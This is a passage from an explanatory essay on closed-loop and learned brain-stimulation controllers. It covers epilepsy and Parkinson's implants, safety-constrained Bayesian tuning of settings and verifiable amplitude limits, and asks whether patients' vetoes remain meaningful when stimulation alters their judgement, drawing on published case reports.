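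A Parkinson's patient can fall back to continuous stimulation at a fixed amplitude, but the RNS implant has no equivalent fallback dose. Its settings specify responses to detected patterns, so if detection fails, there is no good basis for timing the stimulation. Turning off is therefore more cautious and avoids repeated stimulation in response to a faulty signal.

Clinicians can program the implant to match its pulse rate to the rhythm it detects. If it cannot find a stable rhythm, it falls back to a fixed default rate. This fallback affects only the pulse rate, a minor part of the treatment, and the implant still detects when a burst is due.

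Falling back to no stimulation protects the patient from a faulty implant but removes one of the treatments for their epilepsy. Drugs still give some protection, but the patient may not realise that the implant has stopped helping. When a Parkinson's stimulator stops, stiffness or tremor may soon make the loss obvious. NeuroPace warns, however, that RNS patients may not notice a problem unless their seizures become more frequent or more severe.

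A fault in the implant can take time to notice. If someone's seizures have fallen from three a month to about one every eight weeks, the first seizure after a fault would look like any other, and only a second or third in quick succession would suggest that something had changed. NeuroPace asks patients to collect data from the implant every day with a wand and a home monitor, partly so that the clinic can spot trouble sooner. Detecting a fault early therefore depends on a routine that patients have to keep up even when they feel well.

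### The post-approval study

As a condition of approval, the FDA required NeuroPace to follow patients in ordinary care for five years. The study enrolled its first patient in June 2015, and 324 people received implants at 32 US centres. Slides from NeuroPace (2025) report that 271 completed three years. NeuroPace's *Seizure Reduction* gives a median seizure reduction of 62% at six months and 82% at three years, based on 255 patients. The three-year figure leaves out 69 of the 324 people who received implants, about a fifth, and may be too favourable if they did worse than the rest.

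The study had no control group. *Multicenter Post-approval Study of the RNS System in Focal Epilepsy* compares the results with those at the same stage of an earlier RNS study, where the median reduction at three years was 58%. Patients received standard epilepsy care throughout. Part of the improvement over the earlier study could be due to better programming, new drugs, a different mix of patients, or a tendency for people to seek surgery when their seizures are unusually bad.

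The best evidence that stimulation itself helps comes from the trial that supported approval. All 191 participants had the implant, but for 12 weeks only half received stimulation, and neither they nor the people assessing them knew who did. The review *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* reports that seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it, but that the groups did not differ in the share of responders, conventionally patients whose seizures fall by at least half. The trial supports a moderate effect of stimulation over three months, but it cannot show how much of the 82% at three years is due to stimulation.

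NeuroPace compares its 82% with 44% for vagus nerve stimulation and 40% for DBS. These figures come from separate studies of different patients, so they do not show which treatment works best. Long-term safety is also unsettled, since the three-year report listed the five-year safety analysis as pending and the 2025 patient manual still describes safety and effectiveness beyond 24 months as unknown.

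### Consenting to a rule

Most RNS patients would have little use for a veto over individual bursts. They don't feel the burst, it is over in a tenth of a second, and they may have lost awareness to a seizure before they could object. Asking permission each time would defeat the treatment. Patients can realistically control only the policy, which covers the patterns that trigger stimulation, the strength of the response, the caps and any later changes to these.

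Agreeing to a policy in advance is a reasonable substitute for agreeing to each burst of stimulation. Patients who consent to general anaesthetic likewise accept many decisions they will not notice. But an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout and the operation ends within hours, whereas the implant works for years with nobody watching in real time.

Consent before surgery is also difficult because the stimulation policy has not yet been written. The clinician builds the detectors from recordings made after the operation, then enables stimulation, and reviews the settings about every three months. The patient has agreed to let a clinician write and revise the policy, but still needs an explanation of each important change, such as more sensitive detection, a stronger current or the loss of the magnet's stop function.

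Such explanations are easy to arrange because the clinician has to hold a wand within about an inch of the implant to change its settings, so the patient is always in the room. A clinic could describe each proposed change in a sentence or two and let the patient refuse it. Many patients would probably leave the technical choices to the clinician, as Merner and colleagues found with DBS, but they would at least know there was a choice.

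Advance consent also does not replace a workable way to withdraw. Still, there are serious reasons not to let patients stop stimulation for longer at home. They cannot feel when stimulation is doing harm, they might forget to turn it back on, and uncontrolled seizures can kill. If stimulation resumed automatically after a set number of hours, forgetting would no longer be a problem, but patients would still risk a seizure while it was off.

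Pausing stimulation this way would still be a poor test of whether the treatment is causing a problem. Marks and colleagues note that in epilepsy the effects of stimulation may take weeks or months to appear, so a patient who felt no different after an evening without it would learn little. Someone who suspects that the implant is affecting their sleep or mood needs a longer trial without stimulation, with a doctor checking for seizures. The magnet cannot provide such a trial, so the patient's power to refuse depends on how quickly the clinic will see them and whether it takes the suspicion seriously.

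## Learned controllers that act faster than a person can respond

An RNS burst ends before the patient could refuse it, but a clinician chose the pattern that triggers it. In two studies published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers instead used machine learning to find the trigger. Both studies focused on walking in Parkinson's disease, because continuous DBS often helps less with unsteady steps, freezing and falls than with tremor and stiffness. A team in San Francisco timed stimulation to each step, and a team in Lausanne matched it to the patient's current activity.

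### Stimulation timed to each step

The San Francisco system adjusts stimulation within fractions of a second, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announcement *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step* (Krigel, 2026). The five participants had stimulating electrodes in the globus pallidus and additional devices that recorded from other parts of the brain (Parkinson's Foundation, *Two New Studies Show Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation May Improve Walking*).

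The team recorded each person's brain activity while they walked and used machine learning to find the signal that best tracked their steps, as the study's senior author, Doris Wang, describes in NeurologyLive's *Step by Step* (2026). The best frequency and location varied between people, so no single biomarker would have worked for everyone.

A classifier in the implant uses the chosen signal to detect which leg is swinging forward, and the implant briefly raises the current on the opposite side of the brain, all without an external computer. Implants have little memory and processing power, so the team needed signals simple enough to compute on board, which researchers identified through detailed testing in the clinic. Wang says in New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* that future devices will have to discover and adapt to these signals automatically, "with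 minimal clinician intervention".

In the clinic, participants' steps were more regular and symmetrical under adaptive stimulation than under continuous stimulation. The team then ran a blinded crossover trial at home, in which each person tried both kinds of stimulation and neither they nor the researchers knew which was on. Only three of the five participants completed it. They had fewer falls with adaptive stimulation, and their other symptoms remained under control. But the home trial lasted only days and falls are irregular, so results from three people don't reliably show how large the benefit is.

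When the trial ended, the participants still in the study chose to keep adaptive stimulation for more than a year. Wang calls this "perhaps the strongest endorsement". It is encouraging, but people who were unhappy with the therapy or found the study too demanding may already have left. The choice was also a form of user control, because participants could compare two modes over several days and decide which to keep using, even though they could not approve the boost at each step.

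### Stimulation matched to activity

The Lausanne system makes slower changes. It uses decoders, programs that infer from brain signals whether someone is, for example, sitting, standing or walking, and then adjusts the stimulation within seconds. *When brain stimulation learns to walk with you*, an announcement from EPFL, the Swiss technology institute that ran the study with Lausanne University Hospital, reports that researchers built the decoders by applying AI to data from forty patients.

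Each patient had one stimulation amplitude for tremor, stiffness and slowness, and another for walking. In the examples in the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, power in a chosen frequency band rose when the patient walked, and the algorithm lowered the current to the walking setting. This last step looks much like a threshold rule, although EPFL calls the result an "intelligent therapy". Learning served mainly to find a signal that distinguishes the activities.

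Accounts of the study differ on how many people tested the system. The Parkinson's Foundation reports six participants, while the conference proceedings, from a meeting nine months before publication, describe a real-world test in three. The newsletter Cortex Signals reports recordings from 35 people and a test in four. The figures may refer to different stages of the study, but few people used the system by any account.

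Patients walked better during several everyday activities and kept the benefits of ordinary DBS. The decoder also kept working as symptoms changed and patients took their medication, which matters because a drifting signal can stop a beta threshold from working. One participant says in EPFL's announcement that he can walk better and for longer. The team is still considering a follow-up study of long-term outcomes, so it is too early to know whether patients would keep using the system.

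Neither study reported harmful events. The Lausanne approach is closer to ordinary care because it used a commercially available stimulator, whereas the UCSF system needed research electrodes and an investigational device. Medtronic helped the Lausanne team access and refine its technology, and Eduardo Moraud, who led the work, now holds a professorship at EPFL named after the company. These ties make independent replication valuable.

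*Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* describes an earlier double-blind test in seven people, in which an external computer adjusted the current according to the length of their beta bursts. Adaptive stimulation reduced freezing compared with no stimulation, but it worked about as well as continuous stimulation. Faster adjustment does not guarantee better walking, and the gains in the 2026 studies may depend on the signals the teams chose.

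### How much time a veto needs

A person who walks at 100 steps a minute takes one every 0.6 seconds. If it takes 20 seconds to pull out a handset, connect it and pause the algorithm, the person will have taken about 33 more steps before the pause begins. Approving each boost in advance would require 1,000 decisions on a ten-minute walk, each made before a leg movement that lasts less than half a second. Looking at a screen while walking could also cause a fall.

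A faster button would not solve this problem because, as with single-threshold control, the user could object only after the controller had acted. The user could block future boosts but not undo the one that caused the stumble.

Other safeguards can still act, though less well in some cases than they do on a slow controller.

| Safeguard | Stimulation timed to each step | Stimulation matched to activity |
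|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | Impossible | Impractical while walking |
| Clinician-set amplitude limits | Cap every boost, but do not correct its timing | Cap both settings |
| Limit on the rate of change | Removes the boost if it is slow enough for the user to react | Can work over several seconds |
| Exit criteria | Can end automatic control when detected steps become implausible | Can end it when the decoder switches too often |
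| Choice of mode | Works before or after a walk | Works before or after a walk |

Limiting how fast the current can change conflicts with this treatment. Suppose a boost adds 0.5 mA during a leg swing of 0.4 seconds. The current must rise by at least 1.25 mA per second to reach its target before the swing ends. If the clinician limited the rate to 0.1 mA per second, the current would rise by only 0.04 mA during the swing, and the patient would in effect be back on continuous stimulation.

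Amplitude limits cause no such conflict. A clinician can test the resting and boosted currents separately and confirm that the patient tolerates both. But a classifier that confuses the left leg with the right would deliver those currents at the wrong moments without exceeding the amplitude limits.

Exit criteria could catch some of these errors. An implant that detects 300 steps a minute, or five left steps in a row, is probably not following the patient's legs, so it could return to continuous stimulation without waiting for the patient to notice. A classifier that is consistently half a step late would pass both checks, because the count and order of steps would be normal. To detect that error, the device would need an independent measurement, such as one from a motion sensor on the leg.

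The Lausanne design has an advantage when it makes a mistake, because it switches between two settings that people have already tested. Its mistakes are still not harmless. If the decoder misses the start of a walk, the patient walks on the setting meant for tremor and stiffness, roughly as they would have with continuous DBS. If it mistakes sitting for walking, some tremor may return.

### Searching for settings under a safety limit

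Algorithms can now help find those settings. *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) describes a controller with two loops. The inner loop delivers stimulation in response to each change in beta activity. The outer loop observes the results over a longer period and chooses new parameters for the inner loop. The paper tests the controller only in a computer model of Parkinson's disease. Nobody could approve each pulse, but because the loops are separate, a clinician or patient could approve new parameters before the inner loop used them.

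The outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good setting in few trials. After each trial, the algorithm updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that estimates the result of every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then chooses the next setting by balancing the use of settings that look good with the testing of settings whose results are uncertain. Such testing is risky in people, because an untested setting may cause a muscle contraction or worse.

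Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts the choice. In a simple form, the algorithm picks the setting *x* with the highest expected benefit *B*(*x*), provided that

*R*(*x*) + 2*u*(*x*) ≤ *R*max

where *R*(*x*) is the predicted risk, *u*(*x*) is the uncertainty of that prediction and *R*max is the highest risk allowed. Adding twice the uncertainty makes the rule cautious about settings it has not tried.

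The following invented case uses a side-effect score from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), with a maximum of 1.

| Current | Expected benefit | Predicted side effects | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2.5 mA | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3.0 mA | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | No |
| 3.5 mA | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | No |

The algorithm tries 2.5 mA, even though it predicts more benefit from 3.0 mA. The patient reports no side effects, so the model revises its prediction for 3.0 mA to 0.4, with an uncertainty of 0.25. The cautious estimate is now 0.9, and the algorithm may try 3.0 mA next. It thus extends the permitted range step by step from settings the patient has already tolerated.

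*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a robotics paper, explains that an earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, guarantees that performance never falls below a critical value. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* splits the process into two stages, first expanding the safe range and then searching it for the best setting. It gives mathematical guarantees for both stages and reports a clinical test in spinal cord stimulation.

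### Tests in patients

Bayesian searches have already chosen brain stimulation settings for people. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, used one to reduce rigidity. *Modeling and optimizing deep brain stimulation to enhance gait in Parkinson’s disease* reports that personalised settings found with a Gaussian process model improved a combined walking score in three patients.

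Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed test with a safety limit in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*. The participants were nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, all of whom already had working DBS implants. A smartwatch measured tremor while the patient did two standard movement tasks, and the patient rated any side effects from none to severe. A computer combined these results into a score, chose the next electrode contact and amplitude, and sent them to the implant.

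In one phase, a clinician set the highest amplitude for each contact arrangement before the search began. In another, the algorithm could in principle go up to 5 volts and had to learn from the patient's reports where to stop. Without a learned limit, it could have exceeded the 3 to 4 volts at which side effects became more common in a study that Kuncel and Grill cite.

The search tested an average of 15.1 settings with the clinician's limits and 17.7 without them. The best automated settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' usual ones. But with only 15 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference. Both patient and examiner also knew which settings were on during the final comparison.

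The safety arrangements still relied on people, although Sarikhani and colleagues describe the system as removing the need for an expert clinician. Patients reported side effects after each setting, and the team could override the software or shut stimulation off quickly. The algorithm also kept pulse width and frequency fixed and adjusted stimulation on only one side of the brain. These restrictions made the search safer, but they limit what we can conclude from the results about an implant that optimises itself at home.

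Animal research has gone further in letting an algorithm learn safety limits. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) describes a method, tested in rodents, that learns these limits for each subject. The researchers developed it because ordinary Bayesian optimisation does not account for safety and could trigger dangerous side effects.

### How a guarantee can fail

The guarantee depends on the model being right about how risk changes from one setting to the next. In the invented case, the model assumes that side effects increase gradually. Suppose the current reaches a neighbouring nerve tract at 2.9 mA and causes a strong muscle contraction. The algorithm's cautious estimate for 3.0 mA was 0.9, so its rule allowed that setting, but the patient's actual score is 2, which is the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent.

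Risk can also be measured wrongly. Sarikhani and colleagues recorded acute effects such as tingling, muscle spasm, dizziness and changes in speech. A test lasting minutes would miss a change in judgement that took a week to appear, and would record a zero for it. Each further trial would add another zero and increase the algorithm's confidence that the setting was safe.

The search for the best stimulation settings can also fail when the benefit of stimulation is small compared with the random variation in the measurements. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated this case in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. In their simulations, standard methods could not reliably find the best settings when Cohen's *d*, the average effect divided by the standard deviation, was below 0.3. In a real study of deep brain stimulation and reaction time,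 *d* was 0.185.

The algorithms failed largely because they ran too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, where their predictions were most uncertain. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge had given them the true safety limit. A clinic may know some limits in advance, such as a cap on charge density, but it would have to estimate where each patient's side effects begin. Algorithms that kept testing the edges of an estimated range would repeatedly expose the patient to the settings where an error in the estimate matters most. A modified method that avoided the edges worked well in the simulations with effects as small as 0.1, but it has not yet been tested on the slow, shifting symptoms of a patient at home.

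### What a certificate for a neural model proves

Engineers may hope to verify a learned model mathematically before implanting it. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested one kind of mathematical certificate on models that classify imagined movements from scalp recordings. The data came from nine people, and none of the models controlled a stimulator.

The certificate guarantees that if a model's input changes by at most *ε*, its output changes by at most *Lε*, where *L* is a constant calculated from the model. Bindra then made small changes to the input designed to mislead the model. At *ε* = 0.25, the accuracy of a small neural network fell from 59.4% to about 33.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The certified limit still held for all nine people.

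This is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the certificate limits how far the output can move and doesn't guarantee a correct decision. If *Lε* is 10 and the correct answer leads the next one by 2 points, the output can move far enough to change the answer without breaking the certificate. Bindra also applied a stricter test, which counts an answer as safe only if its lead is larger than the possible movement. No answer passed at any level of disturbance above zero, though Bindra acknowledges that a tighter bound might do better.

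The paper's tests with ordinary faults are more relevant to implants. Severe sensor noise or the loss of many channels reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points without any attacker. Bindra added these faults after signal processing, so the figures do not predict how a real device would perform, but they support the case for exit criteria that monitor signal quality while a model is running.

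For a stimulator, it is much easier to verify the limits around the model than the model itself. If the model requests an amplitude *A*model, a separate piece of software can deliver

*A* = min(*A*max, max(*A*min, *A*model))

An engineer can prove that this rule keeps the current between the two limits for any request. This is a strong reason to keep stimulation bounds in a separate layer from the AI, as Marks and colleagues recommend. The proof covers only the amplitude, so the team would still have to test whether the model detects a step at the right time.

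### Who chooses the goal

A controller can stay within every limit and still pursue a goal the user would not have chosen. In the tremor study, the algorithm tried to minimise

*J* = change in tremor score + side-effect penalty

with a penalty of 0 for no side effects, 1 for mild, 4 for moderate and 5 for severe ones. A setting that reduced tremor by 1.5 points but caused mild tingling would score −0.5. One that reduced it by 0.6 points without side effects would score −0.6, and the algorithm would prefer it. Someone who repairs watches might happily accept the tingling for a steadier hand, but the researchers had chosen the penalties in advance.

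Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has proposed a brain co-processor in which a neural network would learn what to stimulate. The network could find stimulation patterns that no clinician would think to try. It would need a measure of success to learn from, and whoever defined that measure would shape every pattern before the user could veto it.

A reasonable measure is fairly easy to find for walking, since most people want steady steps and fewer falls, but harder to find for thought and mood. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes an algorithm that adjusted stimulation in six rats to make them respond faster in a decision task. The algorithm found an effective amplitude for each rat. In a person, a faster response could mean clearer thinking or less reflection, and reaction time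 alone would not show which.

Wang told NeurologyLive that cognition is less clearly defined than gait, but that she expects adaptive therapies for it to become increasingly feasible. She told New Atlas that stimulation could in principle respond to signals linked to mood and cognition "only when needed". For stimulation to work this way, someone would have to decide what counts as need.

Users can have more influence if they compare settings and tell the algorithm which they prefer. The stagewise method can learn from these preferences as well as from numerical scores, and Sarikhani and colleagues cite earlier work that used patients' preferences to personalise stimulation. The watch repairer could then choose a setting that steadies the hand even if it causes tingling. Comparing settings works less well when stimulation targets mood or motivation, because the setting being tested may also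 change what the person prefers.

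## Whether a veto counts when stimulation alters judgement

If stimulation can change what a person prefers, they may want a setting partly because it is already on. This casts doubt on every safeguard that relies on the user to object. The doubt takes the form of a short argument:

- A veto protects the user only if the judgement that exercises it is sufficiently independent of the device.
- Stimulation can alter that judgement.
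- Therefore an unused veto does not prove that the user consents.

Most of the evidence comes from reports on individual patients. The problem is older than coupled AI, and in three of the four main cases below, no algorithm adjusted the stimulation.

### A request for more happiness

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes one of these cases. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells it in detail. Electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had eased a 33-year-old German man's severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

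| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V | About 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 V | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 V | Roughly normal | Roughly normal | Both men agreed on this setting |
| 4 V | 10 | None | He compared it to being high on drugs |
| 5 V | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | Ecstasy almost out of control |

The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik, who controlled the setting, refused, explaining that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. In their article, he and his colleagues argued that a patient's request does not oblige doctors to exceed established therapeutic levels, just as patients do not calibrate their own pacemakers. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to check-ups and the clinic lost track of him.

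There is little evidence that the stimulation, rather than his own judgement, produced his request. He made it at 3 volts, a setting both men considered normal, and he remembered what 4 volts had felt like. Even at 5 volts he could tell that the effect was too strong. Wanting to be happier is also common among people without electrodes.

The refusal rested mainly on the lack of evidence that a higher setting would benefit him. There was also a real risk. Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman with OCD who had a manic episode after stimulation in the same region. A doctor can reasonably decline a request on such grounds without finding the patient incapable of making it.

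### A choice between mania and immobility

In the next case, doctors did find that stimulation had taken away the patient's capacity to decide. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help.

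His doctors could restore his insight and judgement by changing the stimulation, but this left him bedridden. They found no setting that gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks.

The doctors considered him competent when stimulation was off, so they followed the decision he made then. He chose stimulation and admission to the psychiatric ward, and was legally committed there in accordance with his wishes.

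This man chose, while his judgement was clear, a condition in which he would lose it. Agreeing to the treatment later, while manic, would have added little to his consent, because the doctors had already found him unable to decide in that state. His consent therefore rested on the earlier choice, which he made under some pressure. He was unable to leave his bed at the time, and being able to move again may have mattered more to him than the risk of new debts.

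*Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), an article on the ethics of DBS in psychiatry, describes the same case and adds that the range of settings between too little movement and too little restraint narrowed gradually as the disease progressed. For a time, therefore, a compromise setting still worked, and the patient could have discussed what should happen once it no longer did.

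### A patient who could not leave the dial alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports on a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the amplitude with a dial. She found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the amplitude at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

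According to passages quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued despite episodes of a racing heart, and often tampered with the device to try to increase its current. During stimulation, her left side became weak and numb and her verbal abilities declined, but her visuospatial processing improved.

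At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she always demanded it back, and no limit lasted. Over two years she developed anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Nautilus reports that her family finally pressed her to seek help.

Of the patients described here, she had the most direct control over her stimulation. She seems to have understood, at least some of the time, that it was harming her, but she had difficulty acting on that understanding. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" something from "liking" it. He cites studies of people who took amphetamine or L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine. The size of the dopamine surge predicted how much more of the drug they wanted, but it poorly predicted how much they liked it. These studies involved drugs rather than electrodes,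 but by analogy the distinction would explain how someone could keep turning a dial they wished to be rid of.

Frequent use of a control does not prove that the user approves of the result. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, found that people may stimulate regions of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

### A depression implant that acts unnoticed

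In the fourth case, an implant timed its stimulation automatically. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had begun in childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants had failed, as had electroconvulsive therapy.

The team at the University of California, San Francisco, first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days, during which she completed 335 sets of symptom ratings. Using machine-learning models to compare her ratings with the recordings, the team found that gamma power, the strength of fast brain rhythms, in the amygdala was enough to identify her worse periods with an average accuracy of 77%. They also found that stimulating the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, near the reward system, reliably improved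 her symptoms.

The researchers then implanted NeuroPace's RNS System, the epilepsy device, with one lead in each of the two regions. They had used machine learning to find the signal, but the implant itself followed a fixed rule. If activity between about 29 and 125 Hz in the amygdala crossed a set threshold within a two-second window, the implant stimulated the other region for six seconds at 1 mA.

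The implant detected the pattern 468 times a day on average. The team capped stimulation at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total, because stimulation in the evening disturbed the patient's sleep. She reached the cap on 81.1% of days, at 19:40 on average, and the counter reset at 7:00. On a typical day, more than a third of detections would have triggered no stimulation.

She did not know the location or settings of the stimulation. The team chose bursts whose onset she would not notice, so that they would not interrupt her normal activities. At 2 mA, or with other contacts, she could feel the stimulation, and on some trials it worked less well.

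Her depression score fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment and several months later dropped below 10, the threshold for remission. The study had only one patient and no control group, and Scangos and colleagues say they did not set out to test efficacy. Other trials of DBS for depression give reason for caution. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a review, describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly and two large ones that ended early because stimulation did not clearly outperform the control.

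The researchers set the trigger, the dose and the cap. The patient had agreed in writing to take part, and her ratings had helped to define when the implant should act. The recordings used to find the signal were made at least an hour before or after any stimulation, so the trigger reflected her own reports in a largely unstimulated state. None of the other three patients had this form of user control. But her ratings recorded how depressed she felt, not which of those feelings she wanted the implant to change.

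She could not have refused a particular burst, because she did not know when one occurred. She could judge how she felt over days or weeks, but the treatment was designed to change those feelings.

### Does the argument hold?

The first premise is too broad. A manic patient whose arm suddenly cramps can still press the off button, so the veto protects them. Independent judgement matters when the user needs judgement to recognise the harm, as with reckless spending or a loss of interest in family.

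"Sufficiently independent" also needs a definition. One workable standard is whether the user can still understand what the device does, recognise reasons against it and act on them. Requiring that the device have no influence on the user's thinking would be too strict, because successful treatment of depression influences nearly all of it. The woman with the dial recognised the reasons but could not act on them for long. The woman with the depression implant could presumably do all three for the treatment as a whole, but not for a single burst.

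The second premise is only that stimulation *can* alter judgement, and the case of the manic patient is enough to establish that. Doctors publish case reports because the cases are striking, so the reports don't show how often this happens. The disappointing depression trials show that stimulation often fails to shift mood even when that is its purpose. The risk also depends on the dose and the location of the electrode. It would therefore be wrong to treat everyone with an implant as unreliable about their own wishes.

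Even with these corrections, a veto can go unused for many reasons besides consent, such as a flat battery in the handset or, in Benjamin Stecher's case, guilt about the clinic's wasted effort. Altered judgement is another reason, and it is harder to detect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an unused veto can tell a clinician. Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence from the veto, that the user would approve of the stimulation on reflection. Let *a* be the chance that an approving user leaves the veto alone for a month, and *d* the chance that a disapproving one does. If the veto goes unused, the probability of approval becomes

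*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table uses *p* = 80% and *a* = 95%.

| Situation | *d* | Probability of approval after a month without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving users usually act | 30% | 93% |
| Stimulation weakens most objections | 90% | 81% |
| Users cannot tell that there is anything to refuse | 95% | 80% |

In the last row, the month of silence does not change the clinician's initial belief. It is not evidence of coercion either, since the probability never falls below 80%. The clinician needs other evidence, such as the original consent, conversations at follow-up, or what the user says at another setting.

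### Mood, values, insight and recovery

These changes can look alike in a clinic but have different consequences for a veto.

| Change | Example | Effect on the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Altered mood | OCD patients who felt unusually elated for about two days | May bias decisions while it lasts |
| Altered values | A patient who came to care less about things that had mattered to them | The user may no longer object to what they once would have refused |
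| Impaired insight | Parkinson's patients who did not realise they were hypomanic | The user sees nothing to refuse |
| Successful treatment | A patient who felt like themselves again | Often makes the user better able to decide |

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015). Seven had phases of hypomania, a milder form of mania, after a change in stimulation settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed these phases and wished they would last longer. Two also found their energy and high spirits a bit too much, so an altered mood does not always remove insight.

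*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who moved far better after surgery and complained of no side effects, while their families reported harmful hypomanic behaviour. Changing the stimulation settings resolved the hypomania. A pause button would not have helped these patients, because they did not think anything was wrong.

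Altered values are the hardest to identify. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 patients. One became happier and less anxious when the stimulation came on, but also more indifferent: "Like: What do I care?" For someone who has spent years worrying about contamination, not caring may be the goal of treatment. If the indifference extended to their children or their job, it would be a serious loss. The remark alone does not show how far the patient's indifference extended.

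Another patient in the same study said, "Before there was just fear, now I am back again". In such a case, stimulation has improved the person's judgement. An ethicist who discounted this patient's approval because the device was on would be favouring the judgement that the illness had impaired.

Leentjens and colleagues (2017) suggest that the important question is whether patients experience a change in identity as disruptive or liberating. They note that people also revise how they understand themselves after a divorce or a death. Their question is a sensible place to start, but it can't distinguish recovery from mania, since both may feel liberating. A clinician also needs to know whether the person can describe what has changed, whether they are losing anything they used to care about because of it, and whether they hold the same view at a different stimulation setting.

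### Illness and medication alter judgement too

The best reply to the argument about vetoes is that nobody judges their treatment from a neutral position. Depression can convince people that nothing will help, so they may refuse a treatment that would work. Some Parkinson's drugs can lead to compulsive gambling, and the patient may then see no reason to reduce the dose. Doctors do not conclude that every patient on medication has failed to consent. Leentjens and colleagues argue that the ethical questions DBS raises do not differ fundamentally from those of drugs or psychotherapy, although a more invasive treatment calls for more care.

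The reply is largely right. It means that stimulation does not disqualify a decision merely by influencing it, and also that a veto someone does use may be compromised. For example, a depressed patient who switches off a helpful stimulator may be acting on the hopelessness it was there to treat.

Still, Leentjens and colleagues themselves note that patients have less control over deep brain stimulation than over other treatments. A patient can immediately skip a tablet or ignore a therapist's advice, but depends largely on the doctor to adjust a stimulator's settings.

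Stimulation also differs from a tablet in its timing, particularly when the device is adaptive. The depression implant stimulated when it detected a signal associated with distress. If a patient became distressed because the treatment had made her feel unlike herself, the same signal might trigger more stimulation, which could ease the distress that would have led her to complain. There is no sign that this happened to Scangos and colleagues' patient, but a threshold on gamma power could not distinguish distress that was a symptom from distress over a justified grievance.

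The daily cap may have offered some protection against this, although the team introduced it to help her sleep. On most days she had no stimulation from the evening until 7:00 the next morning, so she had regular hours to form a view without new bursts. How independent her judgement was during those hours depends on how long the effect of a burst lasts.

### Deciding in advance

One remedy is for the user to decide beforehand, in an advance directive that binds them even if they later object. Ethicists call this a "Ulysses contract", after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone with a stimulator might write: "If I sleep less than four hours for three nights in a row, and my sister and my doctor both think I am manic, return me to my earlier setting for two weeks, whatever I say at the time."

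The woman with the dial had tried something similar when she asked for limits on her access, but each request lasted only until she changed her mind. A written agreement, with a named person to keep the device and a date for review, might have given her earlier wish more force.

The person bound by the directive may have changed for good reasons. Before surgery, a patient doesn't know what stimulation will be like. Someone who has been depressed since childhood might list unusual cheerfulness and new spending as warning signs, then recover and find that an ordinary holiday meets the directive's conditions. The directive would then override their healthy judgement with one they made while ill.

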